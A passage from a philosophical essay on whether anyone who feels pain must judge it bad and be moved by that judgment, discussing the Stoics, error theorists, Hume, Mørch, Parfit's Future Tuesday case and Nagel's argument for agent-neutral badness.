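The Stoics also thought infants were worth studying, but they held a different view of what infants want. In Book III of *On Ends*, their spokesman Cato says that a newborn is attached to itself and tries to preserve itself, and that it seeks what is healthy and rejects what is not before it has felt any pleasure or pain. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius reports the same view in *Vitae philosophorum*. He quotes Chrysippus, an early head of the school, as saying that the dearest thing to every animal is "its own constitution".

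Seneca offers some evidence in *On Instinct in Animals*. A child learning to stand falls, cries, and tries again, although lying still would hurt less. A tortoise on its back struggles to right itself although, according to Seneca, it is not suffering. Chicks fear cats but not dogs before either has harmed them.

Seneca's best example is the child, because it is hard to believe that a toddler puts up with bruises now to get more pleasure later. An Epicurean could say that the tortoise struggles because being upside down is unpleasant, and Seneca has no way of knowing otherwise. The chicks do seem to avoid danger without having learned that it hurts, but an Epicurean could reply that they are trying to escape fear, which is also unpleasant.

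Even if Seneca is right about all three, pain could still be bad. The Stoics also needed to claim that an infant's first impulses are a poor guide to what is good. Cato compares these impulses to a person who introduces us to someone we come to value more than the introducer. As people's reason matures, they come to care more about acting well than about the health and safety they wanted at first. *Seneca Epistulae ad Lucilium CXXIV*, a commentary on another of Seneca's letters, summarises his view that the intellect, not the senses, grasps what is good. That would answer the comparison with fire, but only for someone who already doubts that pain is an evil. An Epicurean thinks we learn that pain is an evil through the senses.

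### To be avoided, but not an evil

The Stoics held that virtue was the only good and vice the only evil. They called everything else "indifferent", including life, health, poverty and pain, because, according to *Vitae philosophorum*, such things neither benefit nor harm a person. But they still thought people could have reason to care about them. Cato explains that freedom from pain is "preferred" and that people have adequate grounds for rejecting pain, which modern writers therefore often call "dispreferred". Zeno, who founded the school, took the term "preferred" from royal courts, where it applied to ministers promoted to ranks below the king, as health ranks below virtue.

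One of Cato's two arguments about pain is that courage would be impossible if pain were an evil, because a brave man despises pain and nobody can despise something he believes to be an evil. Cicero answers that people are timid because of what pain is like, not because of what they call it. He could have added that facing something seems to take courage only if there is something bad about it, so courage in facing pain arguably supports the view that pain is bad.

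Cato's other argument is that people bear the same pain more easily when they suffer it for their country, so its intensity must depend on their state of mind and not on its own nature. The example of Beecher's wounded soldiers at Anzio would support this argument. But even if a soldier's wound hurts less because he is proud of it, the remaining pain may still be bad.

### Two Stoics in pain

In his dialogue *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero repeats a story that the general Pompey used to tell. Pompey had stopped at Rhodes hoping to hear the Stoic Posidonius, and found him in bed with severe gout. Posidonius insisted on lecturing anyway, and argued that only what is honourable is good. Whenever the pain surged, he told it that it was achieving nothing: "notwithstanding you are troublesome, I will never acknowledge you an evil."

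Posidonius clearly felt the pain, and he was thinking well enough to lecture. But he may have denied that the pain was bad partly to impress a distinguished visitor. "I will never acknowledge" is also an odd thing to say if there is nothing to acknowledge. He seems to have been inclined by the pain in his foot to believe that it was bad, and to have resisted that belief.

The Stoics distinguished having an impression from assenting to it. They thought that some true impressions are so clear that they compel assent, but that other impressions mislead careless people, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. Posidonius could say that his pain looked like an evil the way the stick looks bent. This is close to Bain's account, which allows that something can seem bad to a person in pain who does not believe it is bad.

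Cicero's other story is about Dionysius of Heraclea, a student of Zeno. Tormented by kidney pain, Dionysius cried out that everything he had believed about pain was false. His fellow student Cleanthes asked what had changed his mind. Dionysius replied that he had spent years on philosophy and still could not bear pain, which was enough to prove that pain is an evil. Cleanthes stamped on the ground and recited a line of tragedy addressed to a dead hero, as if to ask whether Zeno could hear this in his grave.

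Diogenes Laertius writes in *Lives of Stoic Philosophers* that Dionysius had an eye disease and suffered too severely to call pain indifferent. Dionysius then decided that pleasure was the chief good and began visiting brothels. The two accounts differ on the disease, but in both, pain made him change his mind.

The former Stoic had every reason to resist the judgment that pain is bad, but his case may not show that pain forces it. He infers that pain is an evil from his failure to bear it, not from what it was like, and that failure might show only that his training had not worked. Years of philosophy would not help most people bear being tickled either. He had presumably been in pain before, as a Stoic, without changing his mind. If only severe pain forces the judgment, the claim is only about severe pain, and Posidonius's gout seems to have been severe.

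Pain can also make people believe things without giving them evidence. A prisoner under torture may come to believe whatever the interrogator wants. Perhaps Dionysius changed his mind in a similar way, because he could no longer hold out. An Epicurean would say instead that Dionysius had finally paid attention to the facts, and that Posidonius was too proud to. We can't tell from the stories which explanation is right, because we know how both men behaved but not how they would have judged their pain if they'd had nothing to prove.

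### Whether the Stoics only changed the word

Cicero has a simpler explanation of Posidonius's denial. He complains that the Stoics deny that pain is an evil but then call it disagreeable, unnatural and hard to bear, which is what everyone else means by "evil". He asks Zeno to show him that it makes no difference whether he is in pain. Zeno could not show this, because he thought people should avoid pain.

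Cicero adds to this charge in the fourth book of *On Ends*. He argues that the Stoics call health "preferred" rather than good, but value it no less than Aristotle's followers, who call it a good. He also points out that the Stoic Panaetius, in a letter about enduring pain, explained what pain is, how far it departs from nature and how to bear it, but never said that it isn't an evil. Cicero takes this omission as a sign that Panaetius rejected the doctrine. It is weak evidence, since Panaetius may have thought that practical advice would be more useful to his friend.

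If Cicero is right, Posidonius rejected only the word "bad" and is not a counterexample. The Stoics thought that something counted against pain, and calling pain pro tanto bad requires no more than that. The philosopher Katja Vogt takes them to hold that matters of value provide considerations for deliberation, which are reasons in a weak sense.

Cato insists that the Stoics and Aristotle's followers really disagree. If two actions are equally virtuous but only one is painful, Aristotle's followers have to say that the painless one is more desirable. The Stoics deny this, just as they deny that wisdom together with health is worth more than wisdom alone. They also think that a wise man on the rack is perfectly happy, and nobody who thought pain made his life worse could say that.

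Pain can be bad in the reason-implying sense, meaning that there is reason to avoid it, or bad *for* someone, meaning that it makes her life go worse. A Stoic accepts something close to the reason-implying sense, since she agrees that there are grounds for avoiding pain, but she denies that pain makes her life go worse. Given a choice between two equally virtuous lives, she would pick the painless one, but she thinks she would be no worse off with the other. The Stoics are therefore a counterexample to the claim that any mind in pain must judge the pain bad for itself, but not to the claim that any such mind must see something against it.

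It is strange to avoid something that would not make you worse off. Cato compares the Stoic to an archer whose ultimate goal is to do everything possible to shoot straight. The archer needs a target to do this, but hitting it is not his ultimate goal. Similarly, a Stoic tries to avoid pain because trying sensibly to avoid it is part of acting well.

Scholars still disagree about how to interpret this. Jacob Klein (not the Colin Klein who writes about asymbolia) points out in *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents* that on the Stoic view health adds nothing to the human good, yet it is ordinarily irrational not to look after it. According to his profile on the CNY Corridor website, he defends an "epistemic" account of the value of indifferents. On such an account, the disvalue of pain would presumably be a guide to what it is appropriate to do, and pain need not be even slightly bad in itself.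 Vazquez (2022), in *The Black Box in Stoic Axiology*, argues instead that the disvalue is intrinsic but conditional on ethical principles approving of acting on it in the circumstances. That is nearer to pro tanto badness, although a pro tanto bad pain stays bad even when there is good reason to accept it. Cicero's charge is therefore mostly fair on Vazquez's reading but mostly unfair on Klein's.

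The early Stoic Aristo of Chios, a pupil of Zeno, really did break with common sense. He said that the best life was one of perfect indifference to everything between virtue and vice. Diogenes Laertius reports that Aristo compared the wise man to a good actor, who plays King Agamemnon or the ugly commoner Thersites equally well. Cicero, who thinks that Zeno agreed with Aristo only in words, imagines asking Aristo how anyone could live without caring whether he was in agony. He has Aristo answer that you will get on splendidly and do whatever seems good to you.

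Other Stoics objected that Aristo's theory would leave wisdom without a function, since there would be no grounds for choosing one thing over another. This is a good reason not to live by the theory, but it doesn't show that he failed to understand his own pain. He is a better counterexample than Posidonius, because rewording his view would not make it agree with everyone else's. But the evidence about him is much weaker. Two ancient critics thought that, of the works attributed to him, only the letters were genuine, and Diogenes Laertius describes no occasion on which Aristo kept to his view in severe pain.

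### Error theorists and their painkillers

Modern error theorists deny that pain is bad because they think no judgment about value is true. Not all of them go as far as Aristo. J. L. Mackie, whose *Ethics* (1977) is the best-known defence of the view, denied that there are objective values but accepted reasons that depend on what a person wants, so he could say that someone who wants a burn to stop hurting has a reason to cool it. An error theorist about every kind of reason would have to deny even that. Only about 5 percent of the professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured an error theory of morality.

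Error theorists presumably take painkillers like everyone else, and a critic might say that this gives them away. Cicero makes a similar complaint about the Stoics, who used ordinary language in public and their own idiom in their treatises. But taking an aspirin is poor evidence of a judgment. If someone wants a headache to stop and believes that aspirin will stop it, that seems to explain what they do, whether or not they also think the headache is bad. (Whether judging it bad would have to move them is a separate matter.)

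Their advice to other people is more revealing. Suppose a friend asks whether to have an anaesthetic before an operation, and the error theorist says "Of course you should." He could explain that he meant only "You'll wish you had if you don't." If he can always replace his advice with a prediction like this, the critic's objection fails. But if he sometimes can't, and thinks that the friend simply ought not to suffer, he holds a belief that is false according to his own theory.

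An error theorist, who thinks it is a mistake to judge pain bad, might still make that judgment when he is in pain, just as a statistician who knows that coin flips are independent may still feel sure, after six heads, that tails is due. This would be evidence that pain tends to produce the judgment even in people who hold a theory against it. But it wouldn't count much against the theory, since an error theorist already thinks that people keep making this mistake and has no special reason to think he is an exception.

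Bart Streumer goes further in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017). He defends an error theory about all normative judgments and argues that nobody, including him, can fully believe it. Roughly, he thinks that a person can't believe something while also believing that there is no reason to believe it, and the theory implies that there are no reasons to believe anything. If he is right, there are no complete and sincere nihilists. But this wouldn't show that pain forces a judgment, because his argument doesn't depend on pain and would apply equally to a mind that had never felt anything. It also applies only to the whole theory, so it doesn't rule out believing that there are reasons to believe things but none to avoid pain.

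### Denying that there is any pain

Daniel Dennett seems to deny even that pain exists. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), he argues that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent. People think that pain is awful by nature, and also that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. Yet patients on morphine sometimes say that they are in pain and do not mind it. Either these patients are wrong about being in pain or their pain isn't awful, so the two beliefs can't both be true. Dennett concludes that nothing fits everything people believe about pain, so strictly there is no pain in the ordinary sense.

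Dennett's claim that pain does not exist is a dispute with common sense about what pain is. It sounds like the most extreme denial that pain is bad, because something that does not exist can't be bad. But Dennett does not deny that people scream, suffer and want it to stop. He recommends giving up the idea that pain has any essential features, and using the word for whatever brain states normally have pain's usual effects. A person can accept all of this and still think it is bad to be in those states, so Dennett is not really a dissenter about pain's value.

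The morphine patient creates a difficulty for people who rely on awfulness being part of the concept of pain. If it is part of the concept, we can't apply "pain is awful" to him until we know whether what he has is pain. Restricting the claim to unpleasant experiences, which asymbolia already gave us reason to do, avoids this puzzle.

### What other people think

Studies of what ordinary people think about moral disagreement don't settle whether people regard pain's badness as independent of opinion. In 2008 the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told people that someone disagreed with them about a statement, then asked whether one of the two must be mistaken. People treated moral statements, such as that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong, as much more objective than matters of taste and almost as objective as scientific statements. But their answers varied with the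 issue. When Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright gave people a wider choice of answers in 2020, most chose antirealist ones.

Neither study was designed to test what people think about the badness of pain. Someone might think that the rules about bank robbery depend on society but that a burn is bad whatever people think, or the reverse. Even if everyone thought that pain was bad independently of opinion, this would show only that the belief is common, which the Stoics knew when they denied that pain is bad.

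### How much force is left

The claim that nobody could feel pain, think clearly and deny that it is bad now looks very hard to defend. A defender could reply that Posidonius was using "evil" in a special sense, which is at least partly true. That reply is much less plausible for an error theorist, who can say that he uses "bad" exactly as his opponents do, to mean that there is reason to avoid the pain whatever anyone wants, and that he thinks no such reason exists. He has not contradicted himself unless something like Hewitt's definition is correct.

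It is easier to argue that the deniers have made a rational mistake, and Cicero shows how. He grants that the Stoics reason consistently from their premises. But premises that lead to a false conclusion can't all be true, and he finds some of the Stoics' conclusions so plainly false that he rejects the premises. Someone could answer an error theorist in the same way, by saying that it is more certain that agony is bad than that any argument against value is sound. On this view, the denier trusts a theory too much. That is a reasonable answer to someone who is still inclined to believe that agony is bad. But an error theorist can reply that he can explain why the belief feels so certain, and his opponent then has to show that the explanation is wrong, which takes more than having felt pain.

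These cases barely weaken the claim that nearly everyone who feels pain judges it bad. Among the philosophers he knew of, Cicero names only Zeno, Aristo and the sceptic Pyrrho as exceptions, and all the deniers discussed here had a theory that required the denial. This suggests, roughly as Lee said, that pain strongly inclines people to judge it bad and that it usually takes an argument to stop them, but it doesn't show that the argument is a bad one.

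## From judging something bad to being moved by it

An error theorist can take an aspirin without judging her headache bad, because she wants it to stop. In the reverse case, a person judges his headache bad and has an aspirin within reach, but has no inclination to take it or do anything else about the pain. If such a person is possible, pain could force everyone who feels it to judge it bad, yet some of them could still have no interest in avoiding it.

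### Why Hume thought belief was not enough

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought that reasoning can discover how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or what causes what, but that neither discovery affects what people do unless they already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes. A cook who learns that the stove is hot keeps her hand away from it only because she doesn't want a burn.

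Hume also thought that desires are not open to rational criticism. As Parfit (1984) explains in *Reasons and Persons*, Hume took reasoning to be concerned with truth and falsity, and a desire can't be false. If someone wants to drink from a bottle of bleach because he thinks it contains water, the mistake is in his belief. Hume therefore held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what you know to be the lesser good for yourself.

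The first of these ideas, now called the Humean theory of motivation, is that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Michael Smith, who defended it in *The Moral Problem* (1994), relies on a contrast between states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, and states that make the world fit them, such as desires. Elizabeth Anscombe had illustrated the contrast with two lists. A man takes a shopping list round a shop, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket.

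Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's. Smith argues that anyone who acts has a goal, and that having a goal means being disposed to change the world to match that goal. A belief doesn't dispose people to change the world, because they normally give up the belief when they see that the world is different. So having a goal requires a desire.

### Three claims that do not fit together

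Many philosophers also accept motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges something bad is motivated against it to some degree, at least if they are rational. The view is attractive because people's motivations so often change when their judgments do. For example, a patient who learns that an operation will be agonizing, and judges that bad, starts asking about anaesthetics.

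But internalism is hard to combine with the Humean theory if the judgment is an ordinary belief:

1. To judge that a burn is bad is to have a belief about it.
2. Whoever makes this judgment is, at least if rational, moved to some degree against the burn.
3. Belief alone never moves anyone, and no desire is rationally required.

According to the third claim, a mind could have the belief in the first claim together with any desires at all, and reason perfectly well. The second claim says that it couldn't. (The part about rational requirement is Hume's other idea. Without it, an internalist could say that rational people always have the desire as well as the belief.)

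Non-cognitivists such as Ayer reject the first claim. If judging a burn bad is more like wanting it gone than like reporting a fact, the judgment naturally comes with some motivation. But then the feeling of the burn could not be evidence that the judgment is true. A mind that felt the burn and did not judge it bad would lack an attitude we have, but it would not have overlooked any fact.

Externalists deny that judging something bad is enough to motivate someone to avoid it. They think people who judge pain bad usually act on that judgment because they also want to avoid what is bad for them. On this view, a mind without that desire could judge its own agony bad and still do nothing to stop it.

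There are two ways to reject the third. Thomas Nagel accepts that anyone who acts has a desire, but thinks the desire may result from seeing a reason. Smith keeps the Humean theory but drops Hume's claim that no desire is rationally required. He thinks that judging an action right is, roughly, believing that you would want to do it if you were fully rational. Applied to pain, this means that someone who judges a burn bad but has no wish to be rid of it falls short by her own standards. But this works for every mind only if all fully rational minds would want to avoid agony, and Hume saw no reason to think so.

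### Whether pain brings its own motive

Unpleasantness might be an exception to this, because it seems both to show people that something is bad and to make them do something about it. Rachels (1998) argues for the first claim, that a severely painful experience gives its subject evidence that the experience is bad in some way. Mørch argues for the second in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*.

Kahane argued that someone who burns her hand for the first time learns why pain is bad. Mørch thinks this person also learns why people in fact try to avoid pain, and that this explanation, unusually, leaves nothing further to explain. We can explain a law of chemistry by laws of physics, but nobody can say why the basic laws of physics hold. Someone who has felt a burn, by contrast, would not go on to ask why something that feels *like this* makes people try to get away from it.

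Mørch adds that a single experience of pain is enough to predict that people will try to avoid it. She imagines Maya, who has never been in pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a sharp nail, she can conclude that everyone will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some reason not to, without watching herself and others step on more nails. Mørch thinks that even if Maya had instead touched a live wire out of scientific curiosity and made herself hold on, she could tell that the pain would have made her try to let go if she had been less determined.

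The claim is about trying to avoid pain rather than succeeding, since a paralysed person may try and fail. It applies only to people who believe they can do something about the pain, and only to pain that feels as it normally does, which excludes asymbolia. Mørch allows that pain might be followed by anything if its effects depended on external laws of nature. But she finds it inconceivable that pain should make people pursue it, or leave them indifferent, *because of how it feels*.

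A sceptic might say that evolution just gave us a strong expectation about pain. Infants seem to expect that objects won't affect each other from a distance, and perhaps Maya's prediction is similar. Mørch replies that anyone can imagine action at a distance and nobody feels they understand why it doesn't happen, whereas avoiding pain makes sense to anyone who has felt it. This is a good reply, but the two expectations also differ because a person thinking about a burn is strongly averse to burns, which may make indifference hard to imagine even if it is possible.

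Masochists are also a problem for Mørch's view. She says people who seek pain always have some other motive, such as an accompanying pleasure, and that such motives only interfere with the pain's normal effect. But Bradford's massage client seems to enjoy the unpleasantness itself. If that is possible, her motive for continuing comes at least partly from how the ache feels.

Mørch could be right without Hume being wrong, because pain is not a belief and Hume himself said that the prospect of pain produces aversion. Mørch thinks the feeling of pain explains, without any additional desire, why people try to avoid it. But she allows that people in pain may always want it to stop, provided that the feeling explains this desire.

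Mørch's argument gives less support to the claim that *judging* pain bad moves people. If the burn itself makes someone pull away, the judgment isn't needed, and a newborn pulls away without making one. A nihilist could accept the whole argument. Mørch points out that some people may find it harder to deny that pain is powerful than to deny that it is bad.

### Depression and weakness of will

The clearest apparent cases of judgment without motivation come from severe depression. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a woman whose husband and children have died in a plane crash. She still believes that she ought to help her ailing uncle, but she has no motivation at all to help him. It would be unfair to call her insincere, and she seems to understand what she is saying.

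An internalist can answer that the depression has made her less than fully rational, which the definition of internalism allows. This answer may be right, but it would be empty if her missing motivation were the only evidence of irrationality. The internalist needs some other sign of it, and depression usually involves several, such as trouble concentrating or a conviction that everything is hopeless.

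Mele's case is also about someone else's needs. A better test of the claim about pain would be a depressed person who had a toothache, judged it bad and did nothing. People in this state do neglect themselves, but they often expect that nothing will help. Mørch's qualification covers them, since she thinks people may stop trying to avoid pain once they believe they can't. The hard case would be someone who was sure the tablet on her bedside table would work, agreed that the toothache was awful, and felt no pull at all towards taking it. It is much easier to imagine her feeling a pull too weak to make her sit up.

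Weakness of will is less of a problem for internalists. They can say that the person is moved but not enough, as they can about Harris and his ice cream. Parfit describes a very common example, the "bias towards the near", in which people knowingly choose a worse pain in a few weeks over a lesser pain this afternoon.

A weak-willed person can judge a later pain to be worse than an earlier one and still act to avoid the earlier one. So even if judging something bad always moves people, it need not move them in proportion to how bad they judge it to be.

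### Rats that returned to a shock

Animal experiments have separated attraction from apparent enjoyment more sharply than any of these cases. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala respond to light. The amygdala helps the brain mark things as worth pursuing or avoiding. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a 0.2 to 0.5 milliamp shock when touched. Whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated the neurons. Control rats got the same light, but their neurons did not respond to it.

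The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding at it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats kept going back. In twenty-minute sessions, they took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed the rod, so some of the shocks were to the mouth. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five of the stimulated rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod.

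The results count against the obvious explanation, that the rats enjoyed the laser and put up with the shocks to get it. Only 4 of the 19 rats in the shock-rod group worked reliably for the laser on its own, and those 4 were no more attracted to the rod than the others. An almost identical rod that gave no shock did not attract the rats even when the laser came with it.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, got a similar result by stimulating only neurons with a particular dopamine receptor. These rats averaged about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than 2 for controls. They could have received the laser stimulation without the pain by staying close to the rod without touching it, but none did this consistently enough to avoid the shocks.

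Both teams think the stimulation made the rats want something they did not like. The rats probably wanted the rod. Warlow and colleagues saw them sniff it closely and sometimes hold back a paw, as if to avoid a shock, before touching it anyway. This looks more like fascination with a painful object than a desire for pain.

How much the shocks hurt is uncertain, because the amygdala helps regulate pain and the laser might have dulled it. The stimulated rats flinched at each shock, as the controls did, but an animal can flinch by reflex. In a separate experiment, a tone warned rats of a shock they could not escape, and the same kind of stimulation made them freeze for longer. A painkiller would not be expected to do that, although those shocks were stronger and went to the feet.

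Nguyen and Berridge also point out that the rats began to avoid the rod when the laser was off, and take this as a sign that the rats had already learned the rod was unpleasant. But the rats still took an average of two or three shocks that day, about as many as the control rats took on their first day with the rod, so these rats could have been learning about the pain from scratch.

Even if the shocks hurt as much as usual, nobody knows whether a rat can judge anything bad, so the experiments can't show that such a judgment failed to motivate. They do bear on Mørch's claim, though she could say that the laser gave the rats a competing motive and that their flinching shows the pain still pushed them away. That seems fair, but the harmless rod did not attract them, so the shock apparently helped to create the attraction. A person given the same stimulation might keep reaching for the rod while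 being quite sure that the shocks were bad.

### Agony on a Tuesday

Expecting pain is different from feeling it. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He chooses a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

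The man has no false beliefs. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. So on Hume's view he has made no mistake. Parfit disagrees: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." The man has no reason to prefer the agony just because it will be on a Tuesday.

Parfit thinks that some attitudes to pain are not open to criticism. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and many people can't stand the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar noises. He considers these likes and dislikes neither rational nor irrational. Criticism becomes possible when people choose among *future* experiences that they know they will like or dislike.

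The example is bizarre, so Parfit compares it with an exaggerated form of the bias towards the near. He imagines another man, who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. We would think it a poor reason that the longer ordeal was more than a year away. Many people reason in a similar way when they put off going to the dentist.

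A man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could remove the arbitrariness by not caring about pain on any future day. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, thinks this would only make his mistake more consistent. If his only mistake were treating similar days differently, becoming indifferent to all future agony would correct it just as well as starting to care about Tuesdays.

### Parfit's agony argument

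Parfit later built an argument on this thought in *On What Matters* (2011). Its target is subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons for acting all depend on what that person wants, or would want after thinking carefully about the facts. The argument is short:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, all future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, people have this reason only if they have some present desire that avoiding the agony would serve, or would have one after informed deliberation.
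3. Someone could lack any such desire even after informed deliberation.
4. So subjectivism implies that this person has no reason to avoid future agony.
5. So subjectivism is false.

Chappell uses "agony" to mean a state that feels entirely negative, to exclude masochists from the argument. The first premise also allows for outweighing reasons.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, defends subjectivism but accepts the first premise. He thinks it is more obvious that we have reasons to avoid future agony than that we have reasons to be moral. He rejects the second premise. When the agony comes, the person will want it to stop and so will have a reason to stop it. He adds that if you will have a reason to get something later, you have a reason now to help bring it about. On this view, the person already has a reason, when making the choice, to avoid the agony on the operating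 table.

Chappell objects that Sobel's principle may give the man a reason to *act* to avoid the agony, but not a reason to *want* to avoid it. Chappell also objects that the principle treats all future desires alike, so a future desire to count blades of grass would generate reasons now, just as a future desire to be out of agony would.

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues against the principle on subjectivist grounds. Suppose you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and live only to make money. The principle would require you to start saving for that person now, however little his life appeals to you. Shemmer also thinks Sobel's defence is circular, because Sobel says that following the principle serves a person's concerns, when the dispute is about whether future concerns count now.

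Other subjectivists, including Street, reject the first premise and think that someone who truly doesn't care about future agony has no reason now to avoid it. Shemmer describes a more familiar case than the Tuesday man's, in which a young hiker jumps from rock to rock along the edge of a cliff. The hiker knows that if he falls, he will be in terrible pain and will curse his younger self for the rest of his life, but he doesn't care. Most people would call him reckless, but it isn't obvious that he has misunderstood anything about pain.

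The argument's first premise is that agony gives people reasons, so the argument won't persuade anyone who denies this. For those who accept the premise, it supports the more modest reading of "force", on which the hiker is conceivable but is failing to respond to a reason.

### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

In a 2009 paper, Street defended the man who ignores future Tuesdays. She thinks a person's reasons depend on his own values, so an eccentric whose values are fully coherent is making no mistake. She also thinks the man seems irrational mainly because we have not imagined him in enough detail.

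According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by Chappell, Street considers two versions of the man. In the first, as in Parfit's story, his attitude changes at midnight. Before then he arranges to be in agony on Tuesday, and afterward he does all he can to escape it. He is like a series of people at war with each other, and if we object to the earlier ones, it may be because they are being cruel to the Tuesday one.

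The second version avoids this conflict because the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Through some odd evolutionary history, he becomes as detached from his pain every Tuesday as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He stays calm throughout the operation and has no regrets afterwards, so his choice to have it on a Tuesday no longer looks crazy.

Chappell thinks this is because Indy does not suffer on Tuesdays. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. So he prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, which is sensible.

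Chappell tests whether Indy is really indifferent to Tuesday suffering by offering him a choice. A machine can make him suffer intensely next Tuesday, after making him believe it is Wednesday so that his detachment doesn't protect him. Or it can make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is as indifferent as Parfit's man, and Chappell thinks he looks just as irrational.

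The reply shows that Street's defence depended heavily on Indy's calm, but not that an agent who chose Tuesday would be incoherent. Street could accept that this agent would scream in the machine and still say that, given what he values, he has no reason to care beforehand. Chappell relies on our finding this choice senseless. Most people probably do, but they already care about their own future agony.

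### Pain now and pain later

Before the operation, the Tuesday man might say "it will be very bad for me, but it's on a Tuesday". If he means it, he judges the agony bad and isn't moved at all, so an internalist has to call him irrational. Or he might say that agony on a future Tuesday isn't bad. In that case his judgment and his motivation agree, and he denies that pain is bad only when he isn't feeling it. In Parfit's version, he presumably changes his mind once the pain starts.

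It is hard to imagine him staying indifferent during the operation. On Parfit's account, someone who didn't strongly dislike a sensation would not be in agony. Parfit separates this dislike from the further wish not to be in such a state, and Bain's Coolman might have the dislike without the wish. But few people find Coolman easy to picture, while people like Shemmer's hiker are common.

In a passage that Sobel quotes, Parfit distinguishes dislike from desire by saying that dislike can't be about the future. "We cannot now dislike this future pain", he writes, though we can want to avoid it. Sobel doubts that this makes dislike something other than a desire, since some desires may also be only about what a person is experiencing now. Either way, a pain that hasn't started can't move anyone to act, so whatever moves a person to avoid it must come from what they now believe and want. Mørch's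 account of why people recoil from a burn therefore doesn't yet explain why they buy oven gloves to prevent one.

Imagination might help explain how judging pain bad moves someone to act. Mørch mentions a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers that the concept of an experience may contain the experience itself, or a faint copy of it. If so, thinking vividly about agony would be slightly unpleasant and would give a person some motive to act, though perhaps only to stop thinking about it. For example, someone who dreads a toothache can get rid of the dread by booking a dental appointment, but also by watching television.

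## From one's own pain to anyone's pain

A person who dreads a toothache and books a dental appointment has judged her own future pain bad and acted on that judgment. She may still not care whether the stranger in the next chair gets an anaesthetic. Like an egoist, she can agree that the stranger's pain is bad for him but deny that it is bad impersonally, in a way that would give her a reason to help.

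### Nagel's burn patients

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, his 1979 Oxford lectures, Nagel imagines people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One of them understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls this question crazy. He answers that pain is awful, and that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the questioner's.

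Nagel admits that he finds it self-evident that pain is bad, and not only for the person who has it, so it is hard to find anything more certain to support the claim. Instead, he tries to show how odd it would be to deny it. If pain is bad only for the person who has it, then someone with a headache has a reason to take an aspirin, but from anyone else's point of view there is no reason for him to have the aspirin. If he looked at the world from outside, he would see everyone pursuing something that matters only to the person pursuing it.

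Each player in a chess game has a reason to try to win, but a spectator need not have any reason to want either of them to win, and nobody finds this peculiar. Nagel would say that people choose to pursue winning, but don't choose to want a pain to stop. That difference is real, but people don't usually choose to fall in love either, and a man's love for his wife doesn't give everyone else a reason to love her.

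Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, looks for a better answer in the experience of pain. He accepts that a person in pain wants to be rid of it for its own sake, not to reduce the amount of pain in the world. But he thinks the person can be aware of how bad the pain is without thinking of it as *theirs*. Someone who had lost all idea of being distinct from other people could still tell that the pain was bad. So a person who steps back and judges "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it" has not left out anything that made the pain seem bad.

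Nagel is probably right about the experience, since a newborn may have no idea of itself and its pain can presumably still be dreadful. But whether a thought is true can depend on something the thinker isn't thinking about. A child who has never heard of time zones looks out of the window and thinks "it's dark". She isn't thinking about where she is, but it is dark only in her part of the world. Similarly, the badness of a pain might depend on whose pain it is.

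Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, gives the egoist a similar reply. A person in agony who lost the concept of himself would still find the pain dreadful, without knowing who it was dreadful for. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects to the hospital example. He argues that even if everyone's pain is equally awful, its awfulness may not give everyone a reason, and he thinks Nagel has not shown that it does.

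In the lectures, Nagel concedes that the evidence does not entail his conclusion. Burns could conceivably be bad only for the people who have them, or not bad at all. But he thinks anyone who takes these possibilities seriously needs a justification, such as a proof that nothing is impersonally bad, and he knows of no good one. On his view, a mind that judges only its own pain bad is unreasonable but doesn't contradict itself.

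### The consistent egoist

Rachels discusses the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's distinction between two kinds of egoist. The first says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. She is easy to refute, because from that point of view an equal amount of someone else's happiness is just as important. The second says only that she ought to pursue her own happiness. She can add that everyone else ought to pursue theirs, so she doesn't have to claim that she is special.

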